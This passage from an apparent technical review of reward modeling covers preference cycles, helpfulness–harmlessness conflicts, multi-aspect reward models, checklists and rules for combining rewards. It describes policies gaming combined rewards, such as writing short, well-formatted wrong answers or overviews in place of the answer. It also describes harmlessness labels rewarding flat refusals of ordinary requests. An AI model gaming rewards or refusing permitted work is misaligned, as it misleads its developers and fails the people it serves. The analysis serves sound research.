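Most of this gain probably has little to do with cycles. With only one plane, which is enough for the A, B, C cycle, the method reached 44.21%. If a policy writes A, B and C equally often, each response wins as much as it loses, so its average is zero and the cycle has no effect on training. When Umer and colleagues used the same arrow-based model with two existing training methods, the length-corrected results were worse than with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size (39.45% against 42.55%, and 38.98% against 40.37%). The rescaling and the monitor seem to matter more. Umer and colleagues list the automated judge and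 the use of only one preference dataset among the limits of their work.

Another approach is to let raters answer that two options are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that gives each option one utility per objective. Developers have to choose the number of objectives in advance, and training becomes harder. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores, so it has no local minimum that is higher than the global one. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that treats incomparability sensibly can keep this convexity for all four possible answers.

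### How often people's judgments form cycles

There is little data on this. Xing analyzed public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Even the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Random voting noise alone would leave about 2.5%, and would leave as much as 4.2% less than 1% of the time, so this unexplained part, called the cyclic component, is probably real.

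The best single score also lost very little information, 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for noise. A single score loses 0.082 bits per comparison on the A, B, C cycle, at least 24 times as much. However, these votes rank models across many prompts and voters. Pooling them can itself create cyclic patterns, as Xing notes, and could also average out cycles in responses to a single prompt.

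Raters can disagree without their majority preferences forming a cycle. If three people rank three responses completely at random, a cycle occurs in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%. With more responses, a cycle is more likely to appear somewhere among them.

Finding real cycles in one person's choices is difficult because people answer inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of the 75 repeats. That rate would be expected if each answer matched a stable preference 80% of the time. Someone with a consistent ranking of three responses and a 20% error rate would still produce a cycle 16% of the time, compared with 25% for pure guessing.

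*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four AI judges on summaries and found no cycles in their judgments for the typical document. Most cycles came from a few documents whose summaries differed only slightly in quality, where one would expect errors.

Researchers disagree about what these cycles mean. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model rankings and training, and concludes that most were noise. This is plausible, but a consistent order may help with these tasks even if some of the cycles were real. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' own choices as a mixture of several consistent orders, much like the three aspects in the example. Neither finding is much evidence about people's preferences.

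Some human feedback can't reveal a cycle in preferences even if one exists. The InstructGPT contractors ranked responses, and one person's ranking can't contain a cycle. To measure real cycles, researchers would need many people to compare every pair among several responses to the same prompt, and to repeat enough comparisons to show how often they change their minds.

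## What single-score models miss in measurements

Even when a single score could represent people's preferences, a trained reward model may learn some aspects of those preferences badly. Researchers have looked for these gaps by testing reward models on one aspect at a time and by examining their hidden states.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for which crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they asked a model for help with tasks such as writing or planning and chose the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The team then treated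 the other response as preferred.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other dataset. A model trained only on helpfulness learns to favor answers that do what the user asks, and in the harmlessness data those are usually the answers it should reject.

One score can still cover both aspects because the reward model also takes the prompt as input. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of the two datasets learned to favor compliance with ordinary requests and refusal of dangerous ones. They suggest that the models may in effect classify the request before scoring the response.

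Larger models coped better with mixed data. In one test, the team used the loss

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

and raised λ from 1 to 10. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. In another test, the team varied the share of harmlessness comparisons from none to all while keeping the total at about 42,000, and the larger models were again less sensitive to the mix.

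The conflict also seems fairly specific to helpfulness and harmlessness. When the team added summary comparisons to the training mixture, large reward models did as well on summaries as a specialist model, without getting worse on either.

The labels caused a further problem in the policies. In an early experiment, the trained policy earned extremely high scores on dangerous prompts, while its scores on ordinary prompts could still improve. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a high harmlessness score. Because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, the data showed what to avoid but included few very good replies to dangerous requests, such as ones that explain the danger and try to change the person's mind. A separate harmlessness score trained on these labels would presumably reward flat refusals too. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem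 by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead of the worst.

Later systems handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness differently. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic started with an assistant trained only for helpfulness and added AI labels for harmlessness, but kept a single preference model. Safe RLHF used a separate model for each.

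### The same conflict in small models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, a third on the helpfulness data, a third on the harmlessness data, and a third on both. The mixed models often did worse than the specialists trained on only one type of data. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got about 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

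The mixed models look better on one benchmark, XSTest, which contains both dangerous requests and safe requests that merely sound dangerous. The table shows how often each kind of reward model preferred the right response, and the last column is the simple average of the other two.

| Training data | Dangerous requests (should refuse) | Safe requests (should answer) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
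| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

Each specialist does well in one column because it almost always makes the same choice. Only the mixed models can tell the two kinds of request apart, but they still failed badly on some other tests. On another set of dangerous requests, they preferred the refusal only 42% of the time, compared with 96% for the harmlessness specialists.

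Tanwar and Atanasova also conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to misleading answers. On one set of pairs where the worse answer looks better, the harmlessness specialists chose correctly 74% of the time and the helpfulness specialists 23%. But on a set of easy, ordinary pairs, the harmlessness specialists chose correctly 18% of the time. They may give low scores to anything that looks helpful, which works when the pairs are designed to mislead.

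For each aspect, the team identified the most active 10% of neurons in the specialist models. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one aspect lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

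Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed models. The two specialists' activity tended to push accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but showed no clear pattern on helpfulness tasks. These results suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons, at least in small models. They tested only the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Anthropic's results suggest that the conflict shrinks as models grow.

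### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Helpfulness and harmlessness are an extreme case of a more general problem. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained a separate reward model on each of five datasets. Two were Anthropic's, and the others contained chat responses, answers based on web research, and summaries. Training on one dataset often lowered accuracy on others, partly because the datasets' labelers had different tastes.

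The team also trained a single model on all five datasets and compared it with the specialists, each tested on its own dataset. With 1.4 billion parameters, the single model averaged 62.4% and the specialists 65.5%. With 7 billion, the single model was slightly ahead, at 70.1% to 69.3%. With 13 billion, the specialists were slightly ahead, at 71.5% to 70.9%. So at the two larger sizes, one score covered all five sources with little or no loss.

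Having five scores helped only if someone knew which one to use. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the scores of the five 7-billion-parameter specialists, accuracy fell to 58.2%. For any test pair, four of the five had not been trained on that kind of data, and their scores diluted the informative one.

The mixed model was, however, less well calibrated than the specialists, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. The team sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions. The typical gap was 5.7 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter mixed model and 3.3 points for the specialists. Changing the weight of each dataset during training reduced the mixed model's gap to 4.6 points while keeping the single score.

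### What the hidden state contains

Accuracy on preference pairs doesn't show why a reward model chose a response. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about mitochondria with one short, correct answer and one long, wrong answer. A model that prefers the short answer may be rewarding correctness, brevity or both.

Reward models that write out their judgments have the same problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that even leading models gave flawed critiques for 20% to 30% of their correct choices. In mathematics, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, probably because the answer to a math problem is harder to guess than which of two responses people prefer.

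Huo and colleagues built a benchmark called MRMBench that examines the hidden state directly. It covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The test for each aspect has four steps:

1. Take roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses with labels for that aspect, such as "correct" or "incorrect".
2. Run them through the reward model, without changing its weights, and record the hidden state at the last token.
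3. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the hidden state.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 new responses.

If the classifier does well, the hidden state contains information about that aspect. The benchmark has an easy version with two labels per aspect and a hard version with three, such as "harmful", "minorly harmful" and "harmless".

The best model in the main results was an 8-billion-parameter version of the arrow-based model from the previous section. It averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one, compared with 75.2% and 62.0% for a baseline built on the same language model. No reward model ranked high on all six aspects. For example, one with 2 billion parameters reached 74.5% on correctness but only 54.5% on harmlessness.

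Some of the scores probably mean little. Five of the 16 models got exactly 90.9% for complexity on the easy version, the score their classifiers would get by giving every response the most common label.

MRMBench also measures what the hidden state contains, which can differ from what the reward uses. For example, a hidden state can clearly encode that an answer is wordy while the last layer gives wordiness no weight. Adding another output won't recover information that is missing from the hidden state, and even when the information is there, a single score may not give it the right weight.

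Huo and colleagues find that a reward model's results on the hard version predict how well a policy trained with it performs. They trained ten reward models, used each to train a policy, and found correlations above 0.8 for every aspect. But the reward models differed mainly in the amount of training data, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and more data probably improved all the aspects together.

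They also used the aspects to decide when to trust the reward. For each aspect, they grouped labeled responses by their hidden states and found the center of each group. During policy training, they discarded any response whose hidden state was far from all of these centers. The policy still learned from a single number, but filtering with information about several aspects made that number more reliable. The policy trained this way beat the starting policy 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% for training that discarded the same number of responses at random.

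### Finding more directions in plain comparisons

Labels for separate aspects are expensive, so recovering the aspects from ordinary comparisons would be useful. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to do this with Decomposed Reward Models in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*.

They start from the last layer's list of weights, which one can picture as a direction in the space of hidden states. Responses further along this direction get higher scores. Instead of learning one direction from the preference labels, Luo and colleagues look for many:

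1. For each of 550,000 preference pairs, subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the preferred one's.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. PCA finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.
3. Treat each direction as the last layer of a separate reward model.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, one for accuracy and one for humor. In every pair, the preferred answer is 1 point more accurate. It is also 3 points funnier in half of the pairs and 3 points less funny in the other half. The differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3). A Bradley-Terry model would learn to reward accuracy and ignore humor, because the preferences about humor cancel out. The first PCA component would be humor, because the differences vary most in humor. A user who likes jokes could then get a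 score that rewards humor.

To adapt to a new user, the method needs a few labeled comparisons. It computes each direction's loss on these comparisons and gives direction i the weight

e^(−loss of i) / sum of e^(−loss) over all directions.

The weighted directions add up to one new direction, so each user ends up with a single-value reward model.

Luo and colleagues tested the 100 leading directions on a benchmark of personalized preferences. With a 2-billion-parameter model, an ordinary single-score layer was right 50.6% of the time on user-friendliness and 69.0% on humor. The best direction for each reached 79.8% and 96.4%. The team picked these directions using the test items themselves, which exaggerates the gain. But with about 80 items per aspect, the luckiest of 100 random guessers would get about 64% right, so luck alone doesn't explain the result.

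The adaptation test is fairer. With five labeled comparisons per aspect, the PCA method averaged 90.0% across five aspects, while the ordinary layer, which had no examples of what the user wanted, averaged 71.4%. A set of random directions reached 84.8% with the same five comparisons, so roughly 70% of the improvement did not require PCA. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the ordinary layer scored 84.4%, the better of two sets of random directions 87.5%, and the PCA directions 93.1%.

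These results are weaker evidence about preference labels than they seem, because PCA ignores which way along a line a difference points. If an annotator had chosen the other response, the difference (1, 3) would become (−1, −3), which lies on the same line. The labels affect PCA's directions only because the method first subtracts the average difference, so random labels would give much the same directions. PCA mainly finds how responses differ, and the user's few comparisons then show which of those differences matter.

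Luo and colleagues also derive an approximate link between PCA and the Bradley-Terry loss, but they don't specify the value of one constant. That value is −1/4, and with a negative constant, the only solution to the final equation gives every response a score of zero. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why the method would work, though the method may still be useful.

### Training one model on comparisons and aspect labels

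Some datasets have real aspect labels. HelpSteer, which supplied five of the six aspects in MRMBench, has ratings from 0 to 4 for each aspect. HelpSteer2 contains about 20,000 responses with human ratings, and UltraFeedback has 240,000 with ratings from a GPT model. Human ratings are hard to collect at scale, and ratings from language models can be poor.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine aspect ratings with plain comparisons in one model. A shared language model computes the hidden state, and two separate last layers, called heads, read it. The comparison head gives one overall score, and the aspect head gives one score per aspect. The team trains everything together on the loss

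loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response) + sum of squared errors in the aspect scores.

The loss averages the first term over the comparisons and the second over the responses with aspect ratings. If the comparison head scores the preferred response one point higher, the first term is 0.31. If the aspect head predicts 3 for helpfulness where the rating is 4, and 2.5 for verbosity where the rating is 2, the squared errors are 1 and 0.25. The second term is then 1.25, and the total loss is 1.56. Both terms adjust the shared language model, so each head benefits from the other's data.

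The main experiment took its comparisons from the Skywork80K dataset and its aspect ratings from HelpSteer2. The team kept only the HelpSteer2 responses that also appeared in Skywork80K, so training the aspect head added new labels but no new text. They then optimized a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from a third dataset, Unified-Feedback, and judged the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on that same dataset. This setup tests how well the reward models perform on prompts unlike their training data.

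One alternative was to train a single-score model and an aspect model separately and combine their scores. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score rose steadily with this method. But in best-of-n sampling with n up to 405, the combined score did worse than the single-score model alone. ODIN, another method, uses separate scores for quality and length. It improved the gold score modestly in best-of-n sampling, but the gold score fell under reinforcement learning. Joint training beat all of these methods in both tests.

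Zhang and colleagues blame the poor best-of-n result on the weakness of the separate aspect model. Their results on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, support this. The table shows accuracy for 2-billion-parameter models, with the aspect scores averaged into one number.

| Training data | Comparison score, trained alone | Aspect scores, trained alone | Comparison score, trained jointly | Aspect scores, trained jointly |
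|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 comparisons, plus UltraFeedback | 68.2% | 50.6% | 72.8% | 63.6% |
| 40,000 comparisons, plus HelpSteer2 | 64.2% | 55.8% | 71.0% | 65.4% |

The aspect scores were little better than guessing when trained alone. Joint training made them much more accurate, though still less accurate than the comparison score. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the smaller datasets, it raised their accuracy from 66.0% to 79.9%.

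In policy training and best-of-n, the jointly trained comparison head did about as well by itself as the average of both heads. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. If comparisons and aspect ratings generally point the same way, then a response's average aspect score is at least

c × comparison score − ε,

where c and ε are constants. A high comparison score therefore guarantees a minimum level of quality across the aspects, on average. The guarantee is loose, though. With c = 1 and ε = 0.5, comparison scores of 1.2 and 1.0 guarantee average aspect scores of at least 0.7 and 0.5, but the second response could still have the higher average. One aspect could also be very poor if the others made up for it.

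This result partly supports both sides of the debate. Aspect labels improved a reward model in ways that comparisons alone had not, which supports the claim that comparisons leave out information. But after training, a single score was enough, and ordinary comparisons greatly improved the aspect scores. The extra information seems to matter more than the extra outputs. It is less clear whether the labels help because they separate the aspects or because they provide more information about quality. Training a second head on one overall rating per response would help settle this.

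The advantage also depends on the reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the plain single-score version showed no clear overoptimization on the unfamiliar prompts, although joint training still gave better results.

A reward model can also take information about aspects of a response as input. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave single-score models four extra numbers for each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. They measured how well the models separated preferred from rejected responses in Anthropic's comparisons, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The extra inputs raised the result from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. These inputs suit that dataset unusually well, since much of it is about harmful requests and refusals.

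### Checklists for each request

A fixed list of aspects can miss what matters for a particular request. If a user asks for a poem without the letter "e", a general helpfulness score may barely reflect whether the poem meets that requirement. Checklists, also called rubrics, address this by setting separate criteria for each prompt.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a checklist method and tests it on a policy with 7 billion parameters. A language model with 72 billion parameters reads each request along with several responses of varying quality. It lists the ways a response could fail, turns them into yes-or-no questions, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. The same model then scores new responses on each question from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a program can check a criterion exactly,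 the method averages the program's result (0 or 100) with the model's score.

Suppose a user asks for a friendly apology that avoids the word "unfortunately". The checklist gives avoiding the word a weight of 100 and friendly tone a weight of 50. A response uses the word, so the program gives it 0 on the first criterion, but the language model misses the word and gives it 80. The average for that criterion is 40. If the response gets 90 for tone, its total is (100 × 40 + 50 × 90) / 150, or about 57. The weakness of averaging here is that the language model's wrong score counts as much as the program's certain one.

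The method uses these totals to label one response in each pair as preferred. It trains the policy on only the 40% of pairs whose responses differ most on at least one criterion. So the separate scores affect which pairs are used for training, but each pair still gets a single label.

The team compared several label sources by their effect on the policy. The table shows results on InFoBench, which measures how many of a request's requirements a response meets, and on the strictest version of IFEval, which checks requirements such as format and length.

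| Source of preference labels | InFoBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Language model judge, one overall score | 76.1 | 68.9 |
| Language model judge, four fixed aspects | 80.0 | 69.1 |
| Skywork reward model, one score | 82.0 | 68.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model, several aspects | 83.5 | 70.2 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 72.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the checklist and the judge that gave one overall score, because both used the same language model and nearly the same instructions. The checklist version scored 8 points higher on InFoBench. Some of that gain may come from the checking programs and how the method selects pairs, but breaking the judgment into specific questions probably helped.

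Checklists have a much smaller advantage over trained reward models. They beat ArmoRM by 0.6 points on InFoBench, and on IFEval they mostly avoided the losses the other methods caused. These benchmarks also favor checklists because both benchmarks score a response one requirement at a time, as checklists do. On AlpacaEval, which compares whole responses to more general requests, the policy trained with the single-score Skywork model did much better than the one trained with checklists.

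A policy can exploit a checklist too. In early experiments, some policies wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The team therefore added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, requiring the response to address the request directly, stay on topic and suit the context. Checking this item is close to judging the response as a whole.

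## What happens when several aspects are combined again

Even with several scores, a training update usually needs one number, because it can only make a response more or less likely. A few methods avoid combining the scores. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses an order of priority among goals to choose which teacher model the policy should imitate. But most systems do combine the scores, and the rule they use can greatly change the result.

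### Five ways to get one number

The simplest rule is a fixed weighted sum. With scores r₁ to r_k and weights w₁ to w_k,

reward = w₁ × r₁ + … + w_k × r_k.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, but hardly at all for a math problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, scores each response on 19 aspects. A small network called a gating layer reads the prompt x and sets the weights:

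reward = g₁(x) × r₁ + … + g₁₉(x) × r₁₉.

The weights are never negative and add up to one. The gating layer learns them from ordinary preference pairs while the rest of the model stays fixed, so annotators' overall choices still determine the trade-off. Most of the scores rose with verbosity, so the team first subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

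ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it builds on. The comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights, and ArmoRM also learned from extra ratings, so we can't tell how much the gating layer contributed.

Safe RLHF, with its separate models for helpfulness and harm, sets a limit instead of a weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, call the harm score the cost. The goal is to

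maximize average helpfulness, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

where developers choose d. A limit needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Annotators therefore also labeled each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learned to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Training turns the limit back into a weight, known as a multiplier and written λ. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) gives the training loss, which combines the two scores in the proportions

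(helpfulness − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).

The multiplier rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also process images, uses the update

new log λ = old log λ + α × λ × (average cost above the limit),

where α sets the speed. Suppose response A has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of 1, and response B has 1 and −1. With λ = 0.5, A comes out ahead, by 2.5 to 1.5 before the division. With λ = 2, B wins by 3 to 1. Earlier, a limit on harmful answers produced preferences that no fixed score per response could represent. Safe RLHF can pursue such a limit because its score changes during training.

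After three rounds, the share of harmful responses to the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also added new comparisons, and the second and third added new attack prompts, so the drop wasn't due to the multiplier alone. A narrower test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier, according to GPT-4. In principle, if the multiplier settles on a value, a fixed weight equal to that value has the same best policy. The multiplier's main advantage may be that it finds this value without trial and error.

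The limit applies only to the average cost. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every response, but such a limit is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

Strict priority needs neither a weight nor a limit. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it in stages. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average rewards for the first and second goals,

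keep only the policies with the highest J₁, then choose the one among them with the highest J₂.

Unlike setting a limit, the method doesn't require developers to know in advance how much safety is achievable. In practice, it allows a small tolerance at each stage. For neural network policies, it still adds the objectives together at every step, with changing coefficients. The first objective's coefficient grows whenever its value, J₁, falls below the level it had reached.

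Some language model teams use looser versions. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research proposals and checks five primary and four secondary requirements. It calls its reward lexicographic, the technical term for strict priority:

reward = number of primary requirements met, if at least four; otherwise, number of all requirements met.

This formula doesn't give strict priority to primary requirements. A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary requirements earns 7, while one that meets all five primary requirements but no secondary ones earns only 5. Giving five points for each primary requirement and one for each secondary requirement would produce the intended order.

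The last method combines policies instead of rewards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy per reward from the same starting model, then average the networks' parameters:

θ = λ₁ × θ₁ + … + λ_k × θ_k.

Here θᵢ stands for all the parameters of policy i, and the λs (which are not multipliers in this case) add up to one. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces nonsense, but these policies share a pretrained starting point and stay close to it. The working hypothesis is that the averaged policy's reward is at least the average of the separate policies' rewards. If one policy scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9, an equal mixture should score at least 0.65 and 0.6.

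This held in the team's experiments. For summaries, mixtures of a policy trained for completeness and one trained for factuality did about as well as new policies trained on each weighted sum of the two rewards. This lets people choose the trade-off after training by trying different mixtures, but they still have to choose it, and each separate policy still trains on a single reward value.

### What a sum hides

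With equal weights, a correct but badly formatted answer gets the same score as a wrong but well-formatted one. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Yuan, Fan and colleagues examined the consequences for mathematical reasoning. They gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, up to one point each for accuracy, format and keeping to a length limit.

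The team mainly used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt, here eight, and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which get 2 points each, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted gets 1.

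This is hard to undo, because GRPO learns about accuracy only from groups with both correct and incorrect answers. If all problems were equally hard, the chance that a group of eight had no correct answer would have risen from about 9% to 47% over those five steps.

The table shows test results averaged over three sets of math problems. The last column gives the three criteria equal weight.

| Weights during training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
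|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, accuracy counts double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Higher for criteria that recently improved | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The adaptive weights are the team's own method. For each criterion, it tracks the mean reward, the standard deviation and the recent change in the mean, then multiplies three factors:

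- Shortfall: log(1 + e^(5 × (average of all the means − this mean)))
- Volatility: 1 + standard deviation / mean
- Lack of progress: log(1 + e^(−5 × recent change))

It then scales the products so that the weights average one. Suppose accuracy has a mean of 0.3, format and length each have a mean of 0.9, every reward is 0 or 1, and none of the means is changing. The shortfall factor is 2.13 for accuracy and 0.31 for the others, and the volatility factor is 2.53 for accuracy and 1.33 for the others. The weights come to about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for format and length. A wrong answer that is short and well formatted now receives 0.4, and a correct answer that is neither short nor well formatted receives 2.6.

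When a reward is always 0 or 1, its mean determines its standard deviation, so the volatility factor is mostly a second measure of shortfall.

### Whether the fixed weights failed

On the equally weighted average of accuracy, format and length, the policy trained with fixed equal weights scored 75.4 and the adaptive policy scored 66.8. Anyone who valued the three criteria equally should prefer the fixed-weight policy, even though it is less accurate. The adaptive policy scores higher only if accuracy gets more than about 51% of the total weight, with the rest split evenly between format and length. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless describe the fixed-weight result as reward hacking caused by combining the rewards.

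Most people would give accuracy at least that much weight in mathematics. The equal weights therefore did not match what the developers wanted, and the policy was optimized for those weights.

However, training with equal weights produced worse accuracy, format and length than either counting accuracy double or favoring criteria that had recently improved. The equal-weight policy therefore ranks last of the three under any positive weights, including the equal weights it was trained with. This supports the team's view that the policy became stuck in a poor solution.

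The adaptive rule raises the weight of whichever criterion lags behind, regardless of its importance. This worked here because the hardest criterion was also the most important. If an unimportant formatting rule had been the hardest, training would have pushed the policy to satisfy that instead. The team also tried giving accuracy a fixed two-to-one preference within the adaptive rule. Accuracy was 60.2, slightly below the 60.7 without the preference, so the preference had little effect.

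In a second task, answering questions with citations, adaptive weights improved scores on both criteria. With Llama-3.1-8B, correctness rose from 37.4 under fixed weights to 65.7, and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4, so the adaptive policy scores higher under any positive weighting of the two.

The third task is the closest to ordinary RLHF. The rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the average rose only from 81.0 to 81.6 with the same Llama model. These scores tend to rise and fall together, so a better rule for combining them can improve little.

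### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO can hide further differences when it rescales the summed reward. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 produce advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 produce the same advantages, although the second response satisfies both criteria instead of one.

Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

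combined advantage = w₁ × A₁ + … + w_k × A_k.

Each Aᵢ is the GRPO advantage computed from reward i alone. With equal weights, two responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 still get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch.

GDPO doesn't always separate a correct, badly formatted answer from a wrong, well-formatted one. If these are the only two responses in the group, their accuracy advantages are 0.71 and −0.71, their format advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, and both sums are zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages in a similar example, where two responses satisfy only the first reward and a third satisfies only the second. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but with equal weights they sum to zero for each response.

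GDPO can separate correct but badly formatted answers from wrong but well-formatted ones when one kind of success is rarer, because it in effect gives more weight to the rarer kind. Suppose one of four responses is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one is neither correct nor well formatted. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5, while GDPO gives the correct one 0.63 and the two well-formatted ones 0.37 each.

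In experiments on tool use, mathematics and code, GDPO usually beat GRPO. But on the hardest math problems, from the AIME competition, all three models trained with GDPO for accuracy and length became less accurate. The accuracy of one model with 7 billion parameters fell from 55.4% to 53.1%, while the share of its answers that exceeded the length limit fell from 85.6% to 0.2%. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed that share, because length was much easier to learn than accuracy.

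Letting only correct answers earn the length reward worked better. The same model then reached 57.7% accuracy with GDPO, and 12.3% of its answers were too long.

Other teams have adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it to train models to answer questions with a search engine. Verma (2026) is more critical, and titles a chapter on GDPO in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

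### Multi-reward hacking

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) formally defines the problem. A combined reward shows multi-reward hacking if every policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward.

Suppose a policy can either guess, which is always short and never correct, or work the problem out, which is correct 90% of the time and never short. If the reward gives one point for correctness and one for brevity, guessing earns 1 and working it out earns 0.9 on average. The team proves that, in an idealized model of this kind, a policy trained with GRPO ends up guessing every time, even if it starts out mostly working problems out.

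Whether this is hacking depends on the true reward, which Li and colleagues have to assume. If the true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, working out the answer is worth 0.81 and guessing 0.1, so guessing hacks the combined reward. If it weights them equally, guessing is the better policy and there is no hacking.

The team then trained Qwen3-4B on math problems with an extra reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct, along with the average length.

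| Reward | At least one of four correct | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 21.9% | 9 |
| Multiplier method | 22.2% | 9 |
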